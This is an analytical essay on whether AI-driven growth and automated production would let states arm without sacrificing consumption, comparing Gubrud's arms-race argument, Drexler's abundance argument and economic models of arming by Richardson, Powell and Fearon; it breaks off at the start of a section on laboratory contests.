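# Would AI-driven growth let states arm without sacrificing consumption?

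## What guns versus butter means and why AI might change it

The guns-versus-butter trade-off is that resources a state uses for military purposes cannot also serve civilian ones. Steel that goes into a warship cannot go into a bridge, and an engineer who spends the year on missiles cannot spend it on medical equipment. "Guns" stands for soldiers, weapons and whatever supports them. "Butter" stands for household consumption, public services, investment and low public debt. Low debt is included because a government that borrows to arm has to raise taxes or cut spending later. Having to give these things up is the budget constraint on arming, and it restrains states that might otherwise arm more.

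Artificial intelligence could weaken the tradeoff between guns and butter. If machines took over much of an economy's work, including building more machines, output might grow so fast that a state could enlarge its forces every year while its citizens also consumed more. Some writers expect this to lead to arms races larger than any in history, because cost would no longer hold states back. Others expect that people with plenty will find less worth fighting over.

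### Opportunity cost in a small economy

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative it rules out. Suppose a country has 1,000 workers, and each one in a civilian job makes 10 units of consumer goods a year. Its army consists of artillery batteries, each of which needs five people to make and repair its equipment and five to serve as its crew. For simplicity, a battery lasts one year. Those ten people could have made 100 units of goods, so the opportunity cost of a battery is 100 units. The country has 10,000 units to consume with no army and 9,500 with five batteries. If *G* is the number of batteries and *B* the quantity of goods, then *B* = 10,000 − 100*G*.

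Real economies depart from this straight line in two ways. First, each further battery usually takes more away from consumption than the last, because the state starts with the people and factories best suited to military work and then has to draw on others. Second, the line applies only when all workers and plants are already in use. If some are idle, a government can put them to military use without taking them from anything else, at least for a while. *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver, 2026) summarises International Monetary Fund research on large military buildups since the Second World War. Output typically rose in the short run, but so did public debt, and governments that want to avoid the debt have to raise taxes or spend less on health, education and social protection.

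The military burden is military spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). In the small economy, with each person's work worth 10 units, GDP is 10,000, military spending is 500 and the burden is 5 per cent. The burden does not measure the size of a country's forces. If it stays constant, military spending grows at the same rate as GDP.

China is the clearest present-day case of a state spending more on its military without devoting a larger share of its economy to it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) puts China's military burden at an estimated 1.7 per cent of GDP in both 2016 and 2025, while its military spending rose 62 per cent in real terms. India's burden fell from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent over the same years, but its real spending rose 39 per cent. At a constant burden, economic growth of 3 per cent a year doubles military spending in about 23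 years. Growth of 30 per cent a year, which no large economy has sustained, would double it in under three years.

Weapons also accumulate. A navy that buys ten ships a year and keeps each for thirty years ends up with 300, and if its orders grow with GDP, the fleet keeps growing. Soldiers' pay, however, tends to rise with wages elsewhere, so a country that becomes twice as rich per head and spends the same share of GDP on its military can afford more equipment but only about as many soldiers as before.

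### How AI could loosen the constraint

AI could raise a country's income, make weapons cheaper, or reduce the number of people that armed forces and arms factories need. The small economy shows how these effects differ.

The first way AI could change the trade-off is by raising income. If 9,000 machine workers, each as capable as a person, joined the 1,000 human ones, the country could make 100,000 units of goods, and a battery would still cost 100. At the old burden of 5 per cent, it would field 50 batteries instead of five, and its citizens would consume ten times as much as before. It could also hold consumption at the old 9,500 units, so that nobody lived worse than before, and spend the rest on the army, which would then have 905 batteries, 181 times the original force.

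The opportunity cost of a battery has not changed, however, because each one still uses up 100 units that households could have had. Richer households would miss those units less because of diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further unit of consumption is worth less to someone who already has more. Growth can therefore allow an enormous buildup with no fall from past living standards, but households would still give up consumption they could otherwise have had.

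*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* describes the mechanism behind the most dramatic growth forecasts. Once AI can do any job, a country can spend its output on more AI labour, which produces more output to spend on still more AI labour. Most economists, as the essay acknowledges, do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly. The effect on growth depends largely on what kind of AI arrives. The research organisation RAND contrasts a scenario in which AI tools make human workers more productive with one in which AI agents perform tasks at least as well as humans and replicate themselves. Only in the second scenario would the size of the human workforce no longer limit output.

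Cheaper weapons would ease the trade-off even if a country's income did not grow. If automation cut the work of equipping a battery from five people to one, a battery would take up six people, its opportunity cost would fall to 60 units, and the 50 people in the original army and its workshops could field eight batteries. This effect depends on weapons becoming cheaper relative to civilian goods. If AI made both cheaper at the same rate, the country would simply be richer. In *Rethinking Our Options*, Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced manufacturing since the 1980s, expects AI to speed up design and flexible automation to speed up production, with lower costs and faster deployment in fields that include military systems.

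AI could also reduce the number of people needed to operate weapons. In the example, cutting the crew from five to one allows eight batteries, the same as cutting the factory work from five to one. Doing both reduces the need to two people per battery, so the same 50 people can field 25. If cheap weapons still need large crews, a state will soon run short of people to operate them. People also limit a buildup in ways that don't appear in a budget. A shipyard short of welders cannot train them in a month at any wage, conscripts may refuse to serve, and voters may object to sending them. A state whose machines did this work would also avoid the rising cost of military pay, so a constant military burden would buy a growing force of every kind.

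### Gubrud's argument that cheap arms lead to arms races

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud (1997), then at the University of Maryland, described what might happen if all these limits disappeared at once. He considered two technologies. One was the molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds products from molecules, including copies of itself. The other was artificial general intelligence, by which he meant systems that could replace the human brain in essentially any industrial or military task, from running a mine to planning a battle. He thought AI could lead to much the same dilemmas even if assemblers proved unworkable. A fully automated production system can by definition reproduce itself, though ordinary factories would do so far more slowly than assemblers.

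He started from the world of the 1990s, when the United States spent nearly as much on its armed forces as all other countries combined. He estimated that it led its nearest rivals in industrial technology by a few years at most. Those rivals could have tried to catch up militarily, but he thought they were deterred mainly by the cost, and also lacked motivation.

Gubrud argued that automated production would remove the trade-off between arms and consumption. A state's military potential would then depend first on its technology and second on its natural resources, and he believed that most countries had enough resources for an arsenal many times larger than any that has ever existed. Labour would no longer matter, because an automated system would not need rest or persuasion. He held that people had so far limited military production more than materials or machines had. Even workers who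 strongly believe in the cause get tired, make mistakes and go home, and they sometimes resist the burden of an arms race.

Every state in peacetime has fewer weapons than it could build, but making up the difference ordinarily takes years of expensive effort. Gubrud concluded that with self-replicating production, a state could build orders of magnitude more weapons than it had, at very little cost. He wrote that a state that held back would be "artificially restraining" itself, and he thought it very unlikely that so large a gap would last. He expected the buildup to begin cautiously. Rivals would notice and respond with similar increases, and before long the states with the technology would be repeatedly doubling their forces.

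Delay is dangerous when a production base can copy itself, because each generation a state misses roughly halves its force relative to its rival's. If the base doubles every *T* days and one side starts *d* days late, the other leads by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*) for as long as both keep doubling. Gubrud supposed that assemblers might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, in which case an hour's delay would mean a disadvantage of sixteen to one. If automated factories took a year to double, a six-month delay would give the early side a lead of only about 1.4 to one.

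Such a lead would be more dangerous because it would be temporary, since both sides would eventually run short of materials or energy. Gubrud imagined a weaker state that starts building early and in secret, then feels it must use its advantage before losing it, and an established power that attacks a challenger for growing too fast. He thought even a lead of a few to one might be enough for a first strike to succeed.

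The weak point is the assumption that states will build weapons because they can do so cheaply, and Gubrud himself supplied the best counterexample. He counted about 125,000 nuclear explosives made since 1945, and judged that production could probably have been several times higher without intolerably burdening the American or Soviet economy. The two governments had no reason to build more. By 1997, none of the five declared nuclear powers was building at close to its potential. Bitter rivals had thus spent decades building far fewer weapons than they could afford.

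One reply is that a nuclear warhead can destroy a city however many warheads the other side has, so past a certain number, more of them add little. The automated forces Gubrud had in mind would fight each other, and relative numbers can decide that kind of war. But this reply narrows his argument, because it implies that low cost would lead to a race only in weapons for which being ahead matters, and only between states with some reason to fear each other. Gubrud seems to have accepted this. He wrote that the most compelling reason to expect an arms race was that rivals would fear the other side gaining a decisive lead and want to prevent it. Low cost would let them act on that fear.

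### Drexler's abundance argument

Gubrud took the idea of assemblers from Drexler's books, but Drexler draws a much more hopeful conclusion from the same productive power. The abundance argument holds that when resources grow enormously, parties have less reason to fight over their shares. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler 2018) illustrates this with two parties who divide a fixed stock of resources, so that whatever one gains the other loses. Drexler then lets the stock grow by 50 per cent, and after that by a factor of a thousand.

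To compare the results, he assumed logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of a party's resources adds the same amount to its welfare. A party's gain is then ln(new resources ÷ old resources). The figures below assume that A and B begin with half a unit each.

| Total after growth | A's share | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 50% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 units | 90% | 0.99 | −1.20 |
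| 1,000 units | 50% | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| 1,000 units | 90% | 7.50 | 5.30 |

With moderate growth, A more than doubles its gain by taking 90 per cent, and B ends up much poorer than it began, so B has every reason to resist. With thousandfold growth, taking 90 per cent adds less than a tenth to A's gain, and B still ends up with 200 times what it started with. A fight puts these gains at risk. If a party that tries to seize 90 per cent and fails gets none of the growth, the attempt is worth making in the moderate case when it has at least a 41 per cent chance of success. In the thousandfold case it needs a 92 per cent chance, and more if failure could mean destruction. Drexler concluded that each party does best to aim for a division that the others regard as reasonably fair.

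The result depends on how the growth arrives. The difference between 90 and 50 per cent in the table is 0.59 at either level of wealth, because under logarithmic utility it depends only on the ratio of the two shares. It looks small in the thousandfold case only because the total gain from the expansion is so large. In a footnote to the written version, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), Drexler conceded that a logarithmic formula values a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 the same as a rise from $100 million to $200 million. He answered that most people with $100,000 would care far more about the first, and that his argument requires leaders to face, in effect, a single decision about a very large change.

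Governments may never face such a decision. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings. If leaders weighed each doubling separately, then on the assumptions above, a 54 per cent chance of success would justify a grab every time. The argument is therefore strongest where leaders expect the whole expansion. Drexler said in 2018 that serious policy discussion could not yet start from such assumptions, and he spent much of his talk on how to prepare people for when it could.

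Gubrud expected the new manufacturing to open the oceans, Antarctica and space to large-scale use. He thought competition for these places would probably be the most stubborn source of tension among the leading powers, even between friendly democracies. Many of the resources needed for a thousandfold expansion might lie in territory that nobody yet owns. Two states could send forces to strengthen their claims even if both preferred almost any division of that territory to war.

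### Power, security and defensive weapons

States pursue more than material welfare. Drexler acknowledged in the 2024 version of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that resource competition is only one cause of conflict. He thought abundance could soften rivalry over status, since great inequality would be compatible with high living standards for all. In the talk, he pictured billionaires building starships while the world's poorest had orbital spacecraft. But he called the desire for power over others "problematic". Abundance cannot give everyone more of this power, because one party gains it only when another is subjected to it.

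Drexler put illustrative numbers on the choice in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025). Two great powers that cooperate get 95 each. If one achieves domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both try for it, either result is possible. He noted that the small difference between 95 and 100 assumes material welfare is what counts, and may leave out satisfactions such as crushing an enemy or recovering sacred national soil.

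With the same numbers, fear can matter a great deal even when greed is weak. A state that is sure of its rival's cooperation gains only 5 by turning on it. A state that expects its rival to seek domination loses 100 if it cooperates alone, but its expected result is zero if it competes at even odds, so competing leaves it 100 points better off. On these figures, the protective motive for arming is twenty times as strong as the greedy one, and abundance has reduced only the greedy one. Drexler accepts the general point. "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security," he wrote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on his essays.

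Drexler's proposal for security relies on defensive weapons. These have to overcome the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which then arms too. In the 2018 talk, he suggested that truly effective and purely defensive systems would offer an "exit door" from it. Analysts usually ask whether a technology favours attack or defence. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he objected that this question assumes roughly equal quantities of each. With enough productive capacity, states could deploy far more defensive systems than offensive ones.

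Suppose that an interceptor costs five times as much as the missile it stops. If two states spend equal sums, the attacker wins. But if an agreement limits each side to 1,000 missiles, and abundance allows each to build 50,000 interceptors, the defender can win even though interceptors cost more. This depends on both sides keeping the agreement, so Drexler combines mass defence with verification. He proposes inspections that reveal specific facts, such as whether a factory is making missiles, while protecting other secrets.

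Gubrud's paper gives reasons for doubt. Defence against nuclear weapons has to be almost perfect, since a single warhead that gets through does unacceptable damage. A state that builds interceptors and shelters on its own also alarms its rivals, because it could then attack without fear of retaliation. Drexler's requirement that states deploy their defences together, under inspection, addresses the second problem. Whether inspection can work depends on the doubling time. If factories need a year to double, inspectors have months to discover that one has switched from interceptors to missiles, but if the machines double in minutes, a cheating state could be far ahead before other states found out. Gubrud thought that states could verify a promise not to mass-produce arms if they opened their territory to monitoring, but he expected a weak system to collapse in a serious crisis.

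In Drexler's hopeful outcome, states also use their new wealth to arm on an unprecedented scale, but with weapons that do not threaten other states. States with automated economies might therefore build very large forces without a dangerous arms race, so high military spending would not by itself show that Gubrud was right.

The disagreement depends on why states stopped arming in the past. If they stopped because they could not afford more weapons, an economy that removed that limit would also remove something that kept the peace, and Drexler's defences and inspections would have to be in place before it arrived. If they stopped because they had as many weapons as they thought they needed, greater wealth might change little until a rival gave them a reason to want more. Nobody has yet seen a fully automated economy, so the evidence has to come from states that grew richer, or struggled to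 pay for arms, under ordinary conditions.

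## Economic models of arming by richer states

In economic models of arming, a state gives up some consumption to buy weapons that improve its chance of prevailing over a rival. A richer state loses less when it gives up a unit of consumption, but it may also have less to gain from winning. The models differ mainly in what they assume the winner gets, and that assumption largely determines whether growth leads to more arming.

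### Two equal states in a contest

In a contest model, each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort or arms. Take two states, each with income *Y*. State 1 spends *g*₁ on arms and consumes the rest, and state 2 spends *g*₂. State 1 chooses *g*₁ to maximise

*u*(*Y* − *g*₁) + *V* · *g*₁/(*g*₁ + *g*₂)

Here *u* is the utility of consumption, *V* is the value of prevailing, measured in the same units, and the fraction is state 1's chance of prevailing. Prevailing could mean winning a war, or getting its way in a dispute because both sides know who would probably win a war.

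State 1 keeps buying arms until the last unit costs as much as it brings. The cost is the marginal utility of the consumption it gives up, *u*′(*Y* − *g*₁). The benefit is *V* times the increase in its chance of winning, which works out at *V* · *g*₂/(*g*₁ + *g*₂)². Because the states are identical, they end up spending the same amount *g*, and the condition becomes

*u*′(*Y* − *g*) = *V*/(4*g*)

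When both states grow richer, marginal utility falls, so the left side is smaller than the right at the old level of arms. Both states then buy more arms until the two sides are equal again. As long as *V* stays fixed, richer states spend more on arms in this model. Whether their military burden also rises depends on how fast marginal utility falls.

Suppose marginal utility is *c*^(−η), where *c* is consumption and η (eta) measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When consumption doubles, marginal utility falls by about 29 per cent if η is 0.5, by half if η is 1 and by three-quarters if η is 2. Drexler used logarithmic utility, which corresponds to an η of 1. The figures below are invented for illustration. Both states start with a burden of 3 per cent, and their incomes then rise tenfold.

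| η | Burden after growth | Arms spending multiplied by | Consumption multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 3% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20% | 68 | 8.2 |

The last row starts from an income of 100, with arms of 3 and consumption of 97. With η = 2 the condition becomes *g* = (*V*/4)*c*², so *V*/4 must be 3/97². At an income of 1,000, the same equation gives consumption of about 797 and arms of about 203.

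Each state's chance of winning is one half in every row, even though both states spend a fifth of their incomes on arms in the last row, up from 3 per cent before. Both would be better off if both cut back, but either could gain by cheating. Their citizens still consume about eight times as much as before, so they might hardly feel the cost. If incomes rose a thousandfold instead of tenfold, the arms burden in this case would reach 84 per cent, and consumption would still be 167 times its old level.

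The income elasticity of military spending is the percentage change in military spending that goes with a 1 per cent rise in national income. In this model it is close to η as long as the burden is small, so statistics on military spending can help to test the model. Economists often assume values of η between one and two when they study household saving or taxes. Those values suggest a constant or rising burden, but a government need not value consumption as a household does. The model covers only one period, so it leaves out the growth that a state loses when it arms instead of investing. Chakraborty (2026), in *The Economics of War*, includes this loss in a model of long-run growth.

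*The Power of Money* (Schroyen and Treich, 2016) calls this type of model a "privilege contest" because the winner gets something other than money or goods. One of its examples is war for purely ideological motives. Its version adds a decisiveness parameter *m*, which measures how much relative effort matters compared with luck. A side that spends twice as much as its rival wins with odds of 2^*m* to 1, and the right side of the condition becomes *mV*/(4*g*).

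An increase in *m* can raise arming even if nobody gets richer. In the example with η = 1, raising *m* from 1 to 2 increases the burden from 3 to 5.8 per cent. At much higher values the solution no longer holds, because a state may do better to drop out than to match its rival. Schroyen and Treich cite estimates of *m* from battle data of about 0.7 for seventeenth-century Europe and 3.4 for the Second World War. These estimates are a loose guide to arms races, because armed forces do more than fight battles, but they suggest that military technology can change the incentive to arm by as much as a large change in income.

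### Cheaper weapons and unequal growth

Suppose each weapon costs *q*, so a state that spends *g* gets *g*/*q* weapons. If *q* falls by the same proportion for both states, it cancels out of the fraction that gives their chances of winning, so neither state changes its spending. At a tenth of the old price, each buys ten times as many weapons. If incomes also rise tenfold and η is 1, each buys a hundred times as many, and the burden stays at 3 per cent.

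Gubrud expected cheap production to lead to huge arsenals. The contest model also predicts them, but for a different reason. In the model, each state wants its weapons to give it an advantage over its rival. When both can buy weapons cheaply, that advantage costs as much as it did before, so cheaper weapons do not reduce the burden on taxpayers.

The result is different if only one state's weapons become cheaper. If they cost a fifth as much as its rival's and η is 1, both burdens fall from 3 to about 1.7 per cent, and the state with cheaper weapons wins with a probability of five in six. Both spend less because the rival would have to spend too much to close the gap, and the leader has little reason to widen it.

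Growth in one state alone has a similar effect. If state A's income rises tenfold while state B's stays the same, again with η = 1, both burdens fall to about 1 per cent. A's arms spending rises 3.4-fold, B's falls to a third of what it was, and A's chance of winning is ten in eleven. The buildup is faster if B then catches up. Both burdens return to 3 per cent, A's spending triples again, and B's rises thirtyfold.

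Schroyen and Treich prove a more general version of this. In a privilege contest, the richer player always makes more effort than the poorer one. If the poorer player gains wealth, both make more effort, because the richer player has to keep up. If the richer player gains wealth, it makes more effort and the poorer one makes less, so total effort can fall.

A state in B's position accepts a one-in-eleven chance of winning. That may be realistic when the dispute is about influence over a third country, but it is much less realistic when B fears conquest, because B may then value winning far more than A does and spend accordingly.

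### What a richer state stands to gain from winning

The calculations so far kept *V* fixed. The abundance argument implies that *V* should fall, since people who already have plenty gain little from taking more. But the same diminishing marginal utility makes it less of a sacrifice to give up consumption for arms. Which effect is stronger depends on what the prize is.

Suppose the prize is a fixed quantity of goods, such as an oil field that yields *r* units a year. If *r* is small compared with national income, the value of winning it is about *r* · *u*′(*c*). Marginal utility now appears on both sides of the condition and cancels, which leaves *g* = *r*/4. If the field yields 12 units a year, each state spends about 3 on arms, whether its income is 100 or 1,000. Tenfold growth therefore cuts arms spending from 3 to 0.3 per cent of income for any of the three values of η in the table.

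Even in this best case for the abundance argument, arms spending only stays level, and arsenals still grow if weapons become cheaper. Schroyen and Treich analyse this contest without assuming that the prize is small. They find that wealth has no effect on effort if people's willingness to take a given gamble does not depend on their wealth. Under another plausible assumption about attitudes to risk, wealth tends to increase effort.

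Wealth reduces effort in what they call an "ability contest", where players give up something other than money to win a material prize. War has often been partly like this, as when a state sends soldiers to die for an oil field. Growth makes the oil less valuable to the state without making the deaths easier to bear. If machines did the fighting, the cost would be mostly material, and growth would make it easier to bear while also reducing the value of the prize. Automation could therefore remove a restraint on fighting that ordinary growth strengthens.

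Suppose the prize is a larger share of everything, as in Drexler's example. Under logarithmic utility, the value of a larger share does not depend on wealth, so *V* is constant and the model predicts a constant burden. With η = 2, the larger share matters less to richer states, but so does the consumption they give up for arms. The two effects cancel, so the burden is again constant. In both cases, military spending grows as fast as the economy.

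Drexler reached a more peaceful conclusion because, in his argument, a party that tries to grab more risks its gains from growth. In the contest model, a state can buy another unit of arms without risking those gains. Abundance may therefore make leaders reluctant to start a war without making them less willing to arm.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer objected in 1989 that most models of such contests treat the value of the prize as given. In a fuller model, the value would depend on how much the contestants produce, which in turn depends on how much they spend on the contest. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, sets out the equations of the model Hirshleifer built on this idea. Each side divides its resources *R* between productive effort *E* and fighting effort *F*. The two productive efforts together generate a joint income:

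*I* = *A*(*E*₁^(1/*s*) + *E*₂^(1/*s*))^*s*

*A* stands for productivity and *s* for how much the two sides' efforts complement each other. The two sides then fight over this income.

In the simplest case, *s* and the decisiveness parameter are both 1, and the sides are equal. If one side moves a unit of resources from production to fighting, joint income falls by *A*. That side bears half of the loss, because it would have received half the income. Its share of joint income rises by 1/(4*F*), and joint income is 2*A*(*R* − *F*). Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *F* = *R*/2, so each side uses half its resources for fighting. Productivity cancels out, and doubling *R* doubles *F*.

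No modern state in peacetime comes near a burden of 50 per cent, because most of what a country produces is safe from its neighbours. If only a fraction of each side's output is open to seizure, the burden in this model falls to half that fraction. As an illustration, a burden of 3 per cent would mean that 6 per cent of output is at risk. Automation might raise the fraction at risk. A conqueror has trouble running an economy whose skilled workers can flee or refuse to cooperate, but robot factories and power stations might work equally well for a new owner, unless the defenders disabled them first. If more of an economy became worth seizing, the burden could rise even without growth.

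When the sides have unequal resources in the model, the poorer side often improves its relative position, a result Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. In the simple version, sides with resources of 200 and 100 each put 75 into fighting and split the income equally. The poorer side's burden is then 75 per cent of its resources and the richer side's is 37.5 per cent. Schroyen and Treich note that Hirshleifer found numerical cases in which the paradox holds and others in which it does not. Where it holds, a poor state may keep up with a rich one by accepting a heavier burden, and there is no reason to expect the richer state to devote a larger share of its resources to arms.

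A state may also arm to survive. Schroyen and Treich discuss an earlier model in which the loser of the contest gets nothing at all. Wealth then encourages arming, both because a richer state can afford arms more easily and because it has more to lose. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer argues that rivals can coexist without anyone to govern them only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and incomes exceed the minimum needed to stay viable. Growth helps meet the income condition but does not change the returns to fighting.

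Grossman and Mendoza (2002), in *Scarcity and Appropriative Competition*, examined how survival changes the effect of wealth. In their model, people divide their time between leisure and competing for a common pool of resources. The fraction of time they spend competing is

[α + *q*′(*E*) · *E* · (*v* − *x*)]/γ

up to a maximum of one. Here α is the weight people put on consumption, γ is the value of leisure, and *E* is the amount of resources per person. *q*′(*E*) is the extra chance of survival that a little more consumption brings, and *v* − *x* is how much better it is to survive than to die. If consumption does not affect survival, the middle term disappears and people compete equally hard whether resources are scarce or plentiful. If it does, and if its effect weakens fast enough as people become better off, scarcity makes them compete harder.

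The same formula implies that people who expect to be rich later compete harder now, because survival is worth more to them. Suppose α is 0.2, γ is 1, *q*′(*E*) · *E* is 0.05 and the value of survival is 4. People then spend 40 per cent of their time competing. If better prospects double the value of survival, they spend 60 per cent. Grossman and Mendoza show that when resources are scarce today, the extra competition can outweigh the benefit of the coming abundance, a result they call the "paradox of anticipated abundance".

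This challenges Drexler's argument that the prospect of abundance keeps the peace. In Grossman and Mendoza's model, people fight because they could lose their share of that abundance if they held back. Their historical examples are societies near starvation, such as Easter Island after its palms had gone, and modern states are rarely that desperate. But a government faces a similar choice if it thinks a rival might overrun it before the new wealth arrives.

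Growth could also make particular resources more valuable, if automated factories needed them and nobody could make more. In *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars*, Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues (2011) show that the incentive to fight over a resource that is running out depends on the elasticity of demand, or how much buyers cut back when the price rises. If demand is inelastic, meaning buyers cut back little, the incentive grows over time. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5, halving the supply quadruples the price, so the remaining half is worth twice as much as the whole was. Dickson (2021) finds that when the price of the contested resource depends on local supply, or when no market for it exists, abundance can raise or lower conflict depending on people's preferences or on production technology. An abundance of manufactured goods therefore would not by itself reduce the motive to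 fight over land, minerals or energy.

### Richardson's model of rival reactions

In a contest model, growth may raise arms spending a great deal, but the states always settle at some level. An older model allows for an arms race without any limit. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, began to describe arms races with equations just after the First World War. The Richardson model is a pair of them:

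d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The two states' arms are *x* and *y*, and the left sides are the rates at which they change. The constants *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The terms *ax* and *by* are fatigue terms, which represent the restraining effect of a state's own military costs. Standing grievances, *g* and *h*, lead states to arm even against an unarmed rival. (This *g* is a constant and has nothing to do with the *g* of the contest model.)

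The race settles down when *ab* is greater than *kl*. If state 2 adds a unit of arms, state 1 eventually adds *k*/*a* units in reply, and state 2 then adds *l*/*b* units for each of those. The original unit has then led state 2 to add *kl*/(*ab*) more. When *ab* is greater than *kl*, this is less than one, so each round is smaller than the last. If it is more than one, each round is larger.

Richardson's fatigue terms can represent the idea that growth removes the restraint on arming. Suppose the fatigue from a given force halves when a state's income doubles, so that *a* = *b* = 1/*Y*. If the reaction coefficients *k* and *l* are 0.5 and the grievance terms *g* and *h* are 0.1, each state's equilibrium arms are 0.1/(1/*Y* − 0.5). Raising income from 1 to 1.5 then triples equilibrium arms, from 0.2 to 0.6. At an income of 2, there is no equilibrium, because fatigue only cancels the reaction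 to the rival's arms and grievance adds 0.1 to each arsenal every period. At an income of 3, the arsenals grow exponentially and eventually double about every four periods.

Growth in one state can be enough to make the arms race unstable. With these numbers, that happens when the product of the two incomes reaches 4. If one state's income rises to 3 and the other's stays at 1, arms settle at 1.8 for the richer state and 1.0 for the poorer one. The poorer state then has five times its original arms, although its income has not changed.

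This is close to the future that Gubrud feared, but the states in the model react automatically and make no decisions about whether to arm or attack, as Fearon (2011) points out in *Arming and Arms Races*. Under the model's equations, they would keep building even after their arms had used up the whole national income. A government that could see where the race was heading would have reasons to stop, negotiate or strike first.

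Fatigue may also be political, since Fearon describes Richardson's term as a population's "resistance" to arms expenditure. That resistance need not fall in proportion to income. Voters in a richer country may want better hospitals and pensions and dislike taxes as much as ever. If *a* and *b* stayed at 1, growth would leave equilibrium arms at 0.2. *Defence Budgets in the Post-Cold War Era* (Skogstad 2015) reviews research on the Cold War in which domestic conditions often explained military budgets better than rivals' spending did. One study found that spending rose before elections. Another compared a domestic model with one based on rivals' spending and found that both performed rather poorly.

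The instability also depends on the assumption that growth weakens fatigue but not the reaction to a rival. Suppose states judge a rival's arms relative to the size of their own economies, so that *k* and *l* are 0.5/*Y*. Both sides of the stability condition then shrink at the same rate, and the race is stable at any income. Equilibrium arms are 0.2*Y*, so the military burden stays constant, as in the contest model with η = 1.

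Neither assumption fits every weapon. A state whose income has doubled has just as much to fear from a nuclear missile, but it may well have less to fear from an invading army if its own army has grown. Skogstad's own study covers 124 countries from 1993 to 2008 and relates each country's military burden to the burdens of others, giving more weight to those whose forces could reach it. He finds a positive correlation, which is consistent with states reacting to one another. The correlation does not settle whether fatigue weakens as countries grow richer, and the case for a runaway race in Richardson's model depends entirely on whether it does.

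### When arming keeps the peace

The political scientists Powell and Fearon modeled states that choose both how much to arm and whether to attack. In these models, a state may arm heavily to avoid a war, so a large buildup is not necessarily a sign of danger.

In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, Powell (1993) analysed two states that repeatedly divide their resources between military power and the things they value for their own sake. Either state may attack in each round. He found sufficient conditions for a lasting peace, and showed that one peaceful outcome is better for both states than any other. In that outcome, each state buys enough arms to make an attack on it unprofitable.

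States must pay for deterrence every year, which can make war tempting. Suppose two states each have income *Y* and spend a share *s* of it on deterrence. If they fight, the winner takes both economies and no longer needs an army, but the war permanently destroys a share *d* of their joint output. Each state has an even chance of ending up with 2*Y*(1 − *d*), so its expected income from war is *Y*(1 − *d*), compared with *Y*(1 − *s*) in peace. Peace is the better choice if *s* is less than *d*. A state with a military burden (*s*) of 3 per cent would prefer peace to a war that destroyed 5 per cent of output, but at a burden of 20 per cent it would prefer the war. Diminishing marginal utility makes war much less attractive, because an even gamble between everything and nothing is then worth much less than its average payoff. The rich states in the last row of the table, with burdens of 20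 per cent and η = 2, would therefore have strong reasons not to take the gamble.

In Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), two states also choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms also help a state get its way in other disputes. Both states would gain by limiting arms, but neither can safely go below the level it needs to deter an attack. Growth does not necessarily change the share of income needed for deterrence. If incomes, the value of conquest and the cost of an adequate defence all rise tenfold, a state faces the same choice on a larger scale. The share would fall if the cost of an adequate defence rose more slowly than income.

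In both models, a state chooses the size of its forces in each period. In Fearon's 2011 model, weapons can accumulate. In every period, each state has an income *Y* and can build one unit of arms at a cost *c*. An attacker wins if it has at least *f* times as many arms as the defender. Conquest adds β*Y* to the winner's income in every later period, and the states value each period's income at δ times that of the period before.

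Arming to conquer an unarmed neighbour pays only if δβ*Y* is greater than *c*(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 and β = 0.02, a unit of arms must cost less than 18 per cent of a year's income. If it costs 30 per cent, a state has no reason to arm for conquest. If income then doubles while the cost of arms stays the same, a unit costs 15 per cent of income, so each state would gain by arming if the other stayed unarmed, and each has reason to fear that the other will arm.

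Once they start, however, their income has no effect on how much they build. They stop at the first level at which neither could win by building one more unit while the other did nothing. This is the smallest whole number greater than 1/(*f* − 1). If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, each state builds one unit. If it needs 1.5 times, each builds three, and if it needs 1.1 times, each builds eleven. At *f* = 1 they never stop building, though neither ever attacks. When they do stop, all further growth in income goes to consumption. This model may describe the nuclear powers that Gubrud discussed better than the contest model does, since they could have afforded many more warheads but saw no use for them.

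Fearon also considers a version in which more arms raise the chance of victory gradually. The states may then fight at the beginning, because building up to a stable level of arms would cost too much to be worthwhile. Growth that made the buildup affordable could prevent such a war. He finds no general answer to whether cheaper arms raise or lower the stable level. That level is higher when attack is easier and when states are greedier for territory. But Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extends Fearon's 2018 model and argues that a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under some conditions.

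Automated production could raise the stable level of arms even if neither state cared about cost. In Fearon's 2011 model, a "unit" is the amount a state can build before its rival reacts. With *f* = 1.5, each state needs three units to feel safe. If automated factories could build ten times as many weapons in the same period, each state would want a stockpile ten times as large. If inspectors could then detect a buildup in a tenth of the time, the desired stockpile would return to its original size.

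## Laboratory contests and opinion surveys

In contest models, whether richer rivals arm more depends largely on the prize. In a laboratory, economists can hold the prize fixed and vary only how much money people have to compete with. Surveys record what taxpayers say they would give up for stronger armed forces.

### Contests with small and large budgets

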